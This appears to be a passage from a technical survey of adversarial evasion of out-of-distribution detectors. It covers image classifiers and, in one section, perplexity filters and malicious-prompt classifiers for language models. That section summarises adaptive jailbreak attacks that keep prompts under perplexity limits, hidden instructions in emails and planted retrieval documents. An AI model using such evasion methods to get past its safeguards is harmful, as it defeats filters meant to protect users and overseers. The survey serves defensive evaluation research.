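Suppose attacks succeed on three of four images, with lowest scores of 0.5, 1.2 and 3.0. Joint success is then 25% at a threshold of 1, 50% at 2 and 75% at 4. One set of attacks gives the whole curve for that budget, although attacks tuned to a particular threshold may do better at that threshold.

Choosing the best attempt for each image can raise the success rate, because different images may need different weights. Suppose there are four images, and λ = 0.25 works on A and B while λ = 1 works on B and C. Each weight succeeds on two images, but together they succeed on three. Choosing this way assumes that the attacker can run the detector privately and submit only the attempt that passes. An attacker who can test only on the live system risks being noticed with every failure.

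The estimate is a lower bound, and each added attack can only raise it. The true frontier never falls as the budget or the threshold rises, since any altered image allowed before is still allowed. If a measured curve falls, the search has missed successful attacks. The gap between the frontier and attack success without a detector is how much success the attacker loses by evading detection.

On this reading, the TriScore sweep gives one point on the frontier for each classifier, at a 5% false-positive rate and a budget of 4/255. The estimate for each classifier is the highest figure in its row: 96.0%, 97.2%, 86.5% and 99.3%. These estimates don't show whether evasion would be harder at 1/255, or against a defender willing to reject 20% of ordinary images.

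### Passing a detector far from the original image

A perturbation budget of 4/255 keeps every image that passes TriScore close to a real photograph, regardless of the detector. Testing whether a detector itself keeps attackers near the data requires a larger budget.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) did this with the reversed attack that Nie and colleagues also studied. This attack succeeds if the classifier keeps its original label after the image has changed by at least a set distance. The classifier then fails by giving a confident answer to an image people can't recognise. In a pilot with five volunteers, people identified only 9% of CIFAR-10 images altered by an L2 distance of 12, about seven times the largest L2 change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The classifier gave all the altered images their original labels.

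Detectors based on top probability or energy flagged none of these images at a 5% false-positive rate, while a Mahalanobis detector, which uses internal features, flagged all of them. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective, with weight λ, and kept the required L2 distance at about 12.

| λ | Label kept | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by top probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
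| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 9% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 1% |

(Borji did not rescale the gradients, so these weights are not comparable with those for TriScore.)

The smallest penalty tested reduced detection from 100% to 0% without any loss of success. The decline further down the table is the same artefact as before. At λ = 1, a thousand times a weight that already evaded the detector completely, the classifier keeps the original label 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

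The attack did not depend on knowing the detector's exact parameters, since the images also passed a second Mahalanobis detector fitted to separate data. The initial 100% detection rate did not hold on a small vision transformer, where the detector caught only 43% to 50% of the images made without a penalty. A penalty weight of 0.001 was again enough to evade it.

These results contradict the manifold claim for this detector only if the images that passed were far from the data. An L2 distance of 12 does not prove that, because two natural photographs of different horses can also be very far apart in pixels. Borji's better evidence is that large changes destroyed the pictures' texture and turned them into unrecognisable coloured noise. However, the volunteers saw only images made without the penalty, and the penalty might have made the pictures somewhat more natural. A penalty with a weight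 of 0.001 seems unlikely to have made such noisy pictures look natural, but only a direct test could rule it out.

### Starting outside the data

An attacker can also start with an image from outside the data distribution. A small perturbation budget then keeps the result close to that image but does not bring it close to the data. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered photographs of unrelated objects, handwritten digits and random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier gave them a chosen label.

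One detector they tested, MagNet, comes close to measuring distance from the data manifold. It reconstructs each image with an autoencoder trained on ordinary images, and flags the image if it differs too much from its reconstruction. The adaptive attack included this difference in its objective. The table shows how often the altered image received the attacker's chosen label and passed MagNet.

| Starting images | CIFAR-10 classifier, budget 8/255 | MNIST classifier, budget 0.3 |
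| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.1% | 0.7% |
| Photographs from the internet | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random noise | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST digits | 18.0% | 32.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack worked slightly better when it started from internet photographs than when it started from images like the classifier's training data. The noise images are the clearest evidence against the manifold claim. Nearly all of them passed, although they cannot have been near the manifold of natural photographs, because noise changed by at most 8/255 per pixel is still noise.

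MagNet did much better on MNIST's handwritten digits. Images from outside the dataset differed from their reconstructions by about ten times the amount MagNet allows, and the attack could rarely reduce the difference enough to pass. Darkening the pixels first, to resemble the digits' black background, raised success from 0% to at most 12%. A detector can therefore keep an attacker near the data when the data are simple enough to model well. Even then, a third of the attacks that started from real digits succeeded.

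Sehwag and colleagues also tested ODIN, an out-of-distribution detector based on a modified softmax confidence. It caught at least 78% of unaltered out-of-distribution images while rejecting 5% of in-distribution ones. After alterations of up to 16/255, it missed between 97% and 99.8% of the photographs and digits. The attack needed no term for the detector because ODIN accepts inputs with confident predictions, which the attack was already designed to produce. ODIN caught 96% of altered noise images on one network but missed almost all of them on another.

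Another classifier, trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images, seemed harder to fool. It missed at most 47.5% of the altered images, and even removing the limit on changes did not bring the figure close to 100%. But an attacker with no limit could submit an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, and 95% of those pass. The best possible attack with no limit therefore succeeds at least 95% of the time, so the search must have missed solutions. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the classifier's gradients were uninformative.

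Training helped more than adding a detector afterwards. Sehwag and colleagues gave an adversarially trained classifier an extra "background" class and trained it on 5,000 altered ImageNet photographs. They then attacked it with other ImageNet photographs, and counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the photograph the CIFAR-10 label they had chosen.

| Budget | Without background class | With background class |
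| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 3.2% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 44.9% | 7.4% |
| 16/255 | 83.8% | 39.1% |

With the extra class, the attacker needed about twice the budget for a similar success rate. The protection carried over only partly to attacks that started from other sources. At a budget of 8/255, the success rate of attacks starting from a different collection of photographs fell from 54.9% to 36.3%, and the success rate of attacks on CIFAR-10 images hardly changed.

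### Attacks drawn close to the data

The opposite strategy is to make the alterations resemble natural variation. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) does this with a normalising flow, an invertible network trained on clean images. The flow converts each image into a list of numbers, its latent code, and the codes of the training images approximately follow a normal distribution. The attack converts an image to its code, searches nearby codes for ones whose images fool the classifier, and then adjusts the result to fit within a budget of 8/255. It has access only to the classifier's outputs.

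Dolatabadi and colleagues compared AdvFlow with NATTACK, which searches in a similar way but adds independent noise to the pixels. They also ran AdvFlow with an untrained flow, which keeps the method the same but removes what the flow would have learned from the data. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors.

| Dataset and detector | NATTACK | AdvFlow, untrained | AdvFlow, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
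| CIFAR-10, local dimensionality | 78.7% | 84.4% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 99.5% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Res-Flow | 97.9% | 99.4% | 67.0% |
| House numbers, local dimensionality | 57.7% | 58.9% | 61.1% |
| House numbers, Mahalanobis | 73.2% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| House numbers, Res-Flow | 69.7% | 74.9% | 64.7% |

On CIFAR-10, training AdvFlow to learn the data distribution made its attacks much harder to detect, even though AdvFlow did not use a detector. The untrained version was easier to detect than NATTACK, so the improvement came from the training. Dolatabadi and colleagues had also trained the detectors on examples of each attack, which gave the detectors an advantage. On house-number images the effect was smaller, and one detector did slightly better against the trained version than against the untrained one.

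Making adversarial inputs follow the data only slightly reduced the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10. AdvFlow, which takes this approach, fooled an undefended classifier 99.4% of the time, compared with 100% for NATTACK, but needed about four times as many queries on average (949 against 238). On house numbers, its success rate was 90.3%, against 98.8% for NATTACK. Against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, AdvFlow succeeded slightly more often than NATTACK and needed about half as many queries.

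These figures give AUROC and attack success separately, for different networks, so they do not form a frontier. They also don't show that the altered images lie on the data manifold. A flow is invertible, so every possible image has a code, including pure noise. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that AdvFlow's images stayed closer to clean data than NATTACK's did, but they measured this with the same flow that had produced AdvFlow's images.

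AdvFlow shows that staying close to the data can help an attacker evade detection, but the altered noise images that passed MagNet show that this is not always necessary.

### Perplexity limits on prompts

Perplexity is a common OOD score for text. It measures how improbable a language model finds a passage, and for n tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

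If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. Automatically optimised attacks often produce gibberish with very high perplexity, so a filter can reject prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak does not have to resemble any particular original prompt, so a limit on perplexity, which is itself the OOD score, constrains the attacker instead of a perturbation budget.

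In an early test, perplexity filters looked effective against attacks. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that a perplexity filter caught essentially all non-adaptive attack prompts on five models. They then added perplexity to the attack's objective and increased its weight. At a weight of 0.1, the prompts nearly always passed a filter on the whole text, but only 20% passed one that checked ten tokens at a time. At that weight, the attack worked no better than sending the harmful request unaltered. The whole-text filter also flagged 6% of ordinary prompts, and the ten-token filter flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high if flagged prompts are simply discarded.

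They suggested that filtering might be more effective for text than for images, because text is harder to optimise, but left open whether better optimisers would change this. As with TriScore at high weights, attack success could have dropped because of limits in the search.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested this with stronger adaptive attacks and a simpler score. They estimated the probability of each token given only the one before it, by counting pairs in a trillion tokens of text. A prompt had to keep its perplexity below 38,276 in every window of eight tokens, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. They argue that a simple score makes the test fairer, because if scoring each attempt required running a large language model, attacks might fail only because the search took too much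 computation, and the system would look safer than it was.

Across ten open models, the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time on average without the limit and 82% within it. The drop ranged from zero on one model to 19 points on Llama2-7b, where success fell from 82% to 63%. The limit therefore lowers the attacker's success rate, but far less than the earlier test suggested. Boreiko and colleagues say that the low success rates in that test created a false sense of security. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results may not apply to current models.

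In the same experiment, an attack designed to produce fluent prompts succeeded only 13% of the time, with or without the limit. The adapted version of the strongest attack succeeded about six times as often. It used more common word pairs than before, but the filter scores only word pairs, so a prompt can pass even if its sentences don't make sense.

In more recent measurements, perplexity filters catch unreadable prompts but miss readable ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports this pattern for emails containing hidden instructions to Google's Gemini models, and notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can trigger false alarms because their perplexity is naturally high. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled the prompts from four attacks and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. Only 61 successful prompts remained from the attack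 that Jain and colleagues had studied, compared with 413 to 444 from each of the others. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026), a filter set to flag 1% of 735 real user prompts caught every successful prompt from a method that ignored naturalness, but missed a third of those from a method whose prompts were more natural.

A perplexity limit may not reduce the attacker's success when prompts are already fluent. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter on 3,000 records, and it flagged none at any of five thresholds. All 346 successful jailbreaks passed, so joint success equaled attack success, at 11.5%.

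Attack text can have a lower perplexity than ordinary text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied documents planted in the collections that a language model searches before answering. A perplexity filter had an AUROC of 54.8% on one collection of general questions and 76.0% on another. On a collection of financial texts, its AUROC was 19.7%, far worse than random, because the planted documents averaged a perplexity of 11.4 and the genuine ones 20.1.

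An AUROC that low means the opposite rule, flagging unusually predictable text, would have scored 80.3%. The planted documents differed statistically from the genuine ones, but in the direction a perplexity filter treats as safe. A defender could flag both extremes, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work against an attacker who aimed for mid-range perplexity.

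## Why detection results and robustness results disagree

In an invented example, two attacks alter the same 1,000 images. Attack A fools the classifier on 950 of them, and the detector flags 900 of those. Attack B fools the classifier on 800, and the detector flags 40 of those.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success | 95% | 80% |
| Successful attacks that the detector flags | 95% | 5% |
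| Joint success | 5% | 76% |

The system gives 50 unflagged wrong answers under attack A and 760 under attack B, but B looks weaker in a robustness table, which lists attack success. If researchers had tried only A, a detection table would make the system look safe and a robustness table would make the classifier look broken. Both tables would be accurate, but neither would show the failures under B.

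Published results disagree in the same way, for several reasons.

### Attacks that ignored the detector

Detection and robustness results disagree most often because the attack behind the detection results never targeted the detector. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2022) gives the example of OSAD, a network that trains on attacked images and also learns to remove the attacker's noise. Its developers had tested how well it detects unfamiliar images by attacking only the classifier. The table shows OSAD's results on CIFAR-10 when the attack targeted the detector instead.

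| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 41.9% | 81.3% |
| Detector | 77.7% | 54.4% |

Without any attack, the AUROC was 82.7%, so attacking the classifier had hardly affected the detector.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then re-tested a range of detectors by attacking each detector's own score, at a budget of 8/255. They attacked ordinary images to make them look unfamiliar, OOD images to make them look ordinary, or both. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets.

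| Detector | No attack | Ordinary images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE (trained on attacked ordinary and OOD images) | 86.8% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 26.1% |
| OSAD | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| HAT (an adversarially trained classifier) | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
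| ATD (their own detector) | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked, every earlier detector did worse than random scoring. This test is severe because the attacks move the two groups towards each other, which in effect doubles the attacker's budget. It also assumes an attacker who wants both false alarms and missed detections. An attacker who only wants OOD images accepted would attack only those images, and in that setting ALOE and HAT still did somewhat better than chance. Those figures may overstate their robustness, though, because the attack on the earlier detectors ran for only 10 steps.

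None of these columns shows joint success, meaning how often an altered photograph is both misclassified and accepted by the detector. The OOD images have no correct label among the classifier's classes, and the attacks on ordinary images aimed to trigger the detector, not to get past it. A paper can therefore report a strong attack on the detector without measuring joint success.

### Weak attacks and failed attacks

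*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors against attacks aimed only at the classifier. A detector's performance depended heavily on the attack. The table shows AUROC for two of the detectors on an ImageNet classifier.

| Attack | Attack success | Energy | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
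| PGD (many gradient steps) | 99.97% | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 93.3% | 74.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepFool (smallest change that works) | 100% | 63.8% | 49.2% |

The Mahalanobis detector would seem nearly perfect if tested only against PGD, and useless if tested only against DeepFool. The energy detector's 0.1% means that almost every PGD image looked *more* ordinary to it than the real photographs did. PGD pushes an image far past the decision boundary, where the classifier is extremely confident, while DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where an energy detector has some signal to detect.

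Failed attacks can distort the results further. On CIFAR-10, FGSM fooled the classifier only 59% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues do not describe removing the failed attacks. If the failed attacks stayed in the test set, about two in five of the FGSM inputs to be detected had not fooled the classifier.

In another invented example, 590 of 1,000 attacked images fool the classifier. Many of the failures stop just short of the decision boundary, where the classifier is uncertain, and the detector flags 390 of the 410 failures. It flags only 300 of the successes. The reported detection rate of 69% could mislead, because the detector catches just 51% of the attacks that fool the classifier. The other 290 successes evade it, so joint success is 29%.

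Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing:

1. Attack the classifier with strong attacks at settings that do not weaken them. They advise against FGSM.
2. Go beyond small networks trained on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet.
3. Plan for attackers who work around the defence, for instance by approximating gradients that it does not provide.
4. Face adaptive attacks, or attacks that make OOD inputs look ordinary.

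They want every new detector to undergo at least the first level, but they do not consider surviving adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable for a detector meant to flag a foot X-ray among chest X-rays, where nobody is trying to fool it. For security, the first level is informative mainly when a detector fails it. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use an attack that ignores it, so a detector that misses those attacks will not stop an informed attacker. Passing the first level shows very little, as the jump in joint success from 16% to 99% on Swin-T illustrates.

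### An average over every threshold

A deployed detector has one threshold, but AUROC averages over all of them, including those that would reject half of all ordinary inputs. Two detectors with an AUROC of 80% can therefore catch very different shares of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose the first scores 80% of attacks above every ordinary input and the remaining 20% below every ordinary input. It catches 80% of attacks. The second gives every attack the same score, which is higher than the scores of 80% of ordinary inputs and lower than the rest, so it catches none.

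Real detectors fall between these extremes. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests of FGSM on CIFAR-10, the energy detector and the one based on top probability both had an AUROC of about 81%. But with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, both let through most of the attacked images, 76% for the energy detector and 67% for the top-probability detector.

This is one reason TriScore could lead 16 detectors on mean AUROC while an adaptive attack reached a joint success of up to 99% against it. It is also why Tramèr's audit had to leave out papers that reported only an AUROC.

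### Different budgets

ALOE's developers tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed 8/255. Papers about "robust" detection use both limits, and whether a detector appears robust can depend on which one they choose.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured how quickly one post-hoc detector fails as the attack budget grows. The detector, GEN, uses a generalised entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities. When they attacked OOD images to make them look like CIFAR-10 images, GEN's AUROC was 57% at 2/255, 24% at 4/255 and 3.5% at 8/255. A paper that stopped at 2/255 would therefore report a weakened detector, while one that started at 8/255 would report a detector that usually rates attacked OOD images as more in-distribution than real CIFAR-10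 images.

### Unfamiliar objects are a different problem

Most OOD detectors are built and tested to recognise new kinds of object. Lorenz and colleagues criticise developers for presenting them as ready for the real world based on such tests. A detector can do well on these tests and still fail under attack, as the vision transformer in the re-evaluation did when its AUROC fell from 99.5% to zero.

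Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these detectors are unsuited even to finding new objects. The detectors are meant to decide whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data, but feature-based detectors check whether its features are unusual, and confidence-based detectors check whether the classifier is unsure. An unfamiliar input may have ordinary features and still be classified confidently.

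In one experiment, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the classifier had not learned them.

Confidence detectors can flag ordinary inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Confidence detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which were not in the training data, as about ordinary photographs.

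Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem, because with unlimited training data it would vanish even for unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, detection based on epistemic uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

Density models have a related weakness. Suppose ordinary inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs come from the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A perfect density model of the ordinary data gives −3 and 3 the same OOD score, although −3 almost certainly came from the ordinary distribution. This model's AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives larger numbers higher OOD scores and reaches 92%, the best possible. The best detector ranks inputs by how probable they are under the OOD distribution relative to the ordinary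 one, and that ratio can't be calculated from a model of the ordinary data alone.

Li and colleagues describe part of the error as irreducible. They estimated this part by training a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, which a real defender would not have, and counting the images it could not separate. This may overstate the irreducible error, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. They also found that larger models with more training data do better, but even the largest they tested, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5% on a hard dataset.

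Their argument concerns natural changes, but part of it also applies to attacks. They point out that good networks are designed to ignore changes that leave the label intact, so the networks' predictions are a poor signal of such changes. If a classifier resists an attack completely, an altered photograph of a cat may produce much the same output as the original. A detector that uses this output will accept the photograph, which counts as a miss even though the classifier labelled it correctly. Making a classifier more robust can therefore make its detection results look worse.

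### Ordinary changes that set off the alarm

A threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs in the laboratory may reject far more once lighting, cameras or users change. Test sets drawn from the same source as the training data don't show this, so USAD checked its batch test on a newer set of photographs.

Even mild noise can make a detector much worse. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2025) added random noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and tested whether detectors could tell the two datasets apart. The AUROC of VOS, a detector trained on synthetic outliers, fell from 87.9% to 56.2%, although the noise had not been optimised to fool it.

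Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on a large collection of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that it usually improved detection of new objects, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, a loss that detection results alone would not show.

The same problem affects filters for language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studies classifiers that use a model's internal activations to recognise malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or documents. Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Standard cross-validation trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets. Fomin also tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others.

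For a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 99.6% in cross-validation and 91.2% on unseen datasets. The difference ranged from 8 to 16.5 points across four language models. On legitimate emails from Enron, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6% when the training data included no Enron emails, so false alarms rose from about 1% of emails to 17%. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, however.

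The likely explanation is that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise datasets. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and 11 of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of these was enough to get the label right. This cannot explain all of the drop in accuracy, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on datasets containing both kinds of prompt. Seven standard techniques for handling new data sources failed to close the gap.

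Fomin's tests of other filters show why a detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. Deepset's commercial-style detector caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of harmless ones. When Fomin asked a language model to judge the prompts, rewording the request raised detection of hidden instructions from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

Fomin stresses that testing a classifier on a held-out dataset does not measure adversarial robustness, because nobody adapted the prompts to evade the classifier. A classifier can do well on unseen datasets and still fail against an attacker who studies it.

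### Detectors built to withstand attacks

Several recent detectors aim to work on both clean and attacked images. One of them, *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024), trains on artificial outliers that resemble the ordinary data. It looks up words close to the name of each class, such as "nail" for "screw", and uses an image generator to turn ordinary pictures into pictures of those objects. A classifier then learns to separate real images from generated ones while both are under attack.

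AROS (Mirzaei and Mathis) creates its outliers in the feature space of an adversarially trained network, so it needs no extra images. The features then pass through a layer whose state settles like a physical system coming to rest. Training gives ordinary and unfamiliar inputs different resting positions and makes small disturbances more likely to die away before the layer produces its output.

ROSS, from Stoica and colleagues, is a post-hoc detector. It adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy with an existing detector and takes the median. If the median is high enough for the image to look ordinary, ROSS raises the score further when the 25 scores agree closely. (Here a high score means ordinary.)

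The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | OOD images | No attack | Under attack | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RODEO, developers' test | Nine datasets | 93.2% | 69.5% | 1,000 steps, both kinds of image |
| RODEO, re-tested by Mirzaei and Mathis | CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 37.8% | 1,000 steps, both kinds of image |
| AROS | CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 80.1% | 1,000 steps, both kinds of image |
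| ROSS, using a detector called fDBD | Six datasets | 86.6% | 58.8% | 40 steps, OOD images only |

The two RODEO rows differ by more than 30 points under attack. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute the difference to the OOD images. The developers' nine datasets include handwritten digits, which are easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10 photographs, while CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of other objects.

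RODEO and AROS were also tested against AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks) and an adaptive version of it. RODEO's AUROC stayed at about 69% in its developers' tests, and AROS's fell to 78.9% and 76.4%.

AROS has the best figures, but they may overstate its robustness. In one experiment, its developers replaced the feature network with one that had never trained on attacked images, and the AUROC under attack was still 56.7%. That is surprisingly high, because attacks such as Sabour's and SIA can match an altered image's features in an ordinary network to those of a natural image, and any layer placed on top would then score the two alike. The 1,000-step attack may have missed inputs that would have fooled the detector, perhaps because gradients through the settling layer are hard to follow. An attack that matched the features directly would help check this.

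ROSS has a clearer gap in its testing. The 40-step attack followed the gradient of the underlying detector's score, not of ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues did try an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, at 4/255 and with only five noisy copies. It lowered the AUROC about 3 points less than the ordinary attack. They take this as support for their main results, but an attacker who knows about ROSS can do anything that one who ignores it can, so a weaker adaptive attack means its search for adversarial inputs was poor.

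ROSS also shows how much clean performance a developer can trade for robustness by changing one setting. The figures below are for the version based on GEN.

| Size of added noise | No attack | OOD images attacked at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 (the standard setting) | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

At the highest noise level, ROSS's performance barely drops under attack because it is already low without one. The drop from clean to attacked performance is therefore a bad measure of robustness by itself.

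The headline figures for these three detectors all measure how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images. They don't show how often an altered photograph of a familiar object would get a wrong label and still get past the detector.

### What a report should contain

To let readers compare its detection and robustness figures, a report needs at least the following:

- **The attack.** State its objective, whether it includes the detector's score, and what the attacker knows. Give the number of steps and restarts, and every weight tried.
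- **The budget.** Give the distance measure and results at several budgets, including one so large that a competent attack must succeed.
- **The inputs.** Say whether the attack altered ordinary images, OOD images or both, which datasets they came from, and whether the counts include images that the classifier misread beforehand.
- **The threshold.** Use one threshold for all the main results. Give its false-positive rate on ordinary inputs and on harmlessly changed ones, such as photographs from a different camera.
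- **Four counts at that threshold.** Count the attacked inputs that fooled the classifier and passed, fooled it and were flagged, failed and passed, and failed and were flagged.
- **A comparison without the detector.** Run the strongest available attack on the classifier alone, with the same inputs and budget.

The four counts are easy to report and resolve most of the confusion. Suppose that of 1,000 images altered by attack B, 760 fool the classifier and evade the detector, 40 fool the classifier but are flagged, 170 fail to fool the classifier and are not flagged, and 30 fail and are flagged. Attack success is then 80% and joint success is 76%. The detector flags 7% of all attacked images but only 5% of the successful ones. A paper can also report an AUROC, but readers can't work out the counts from it.
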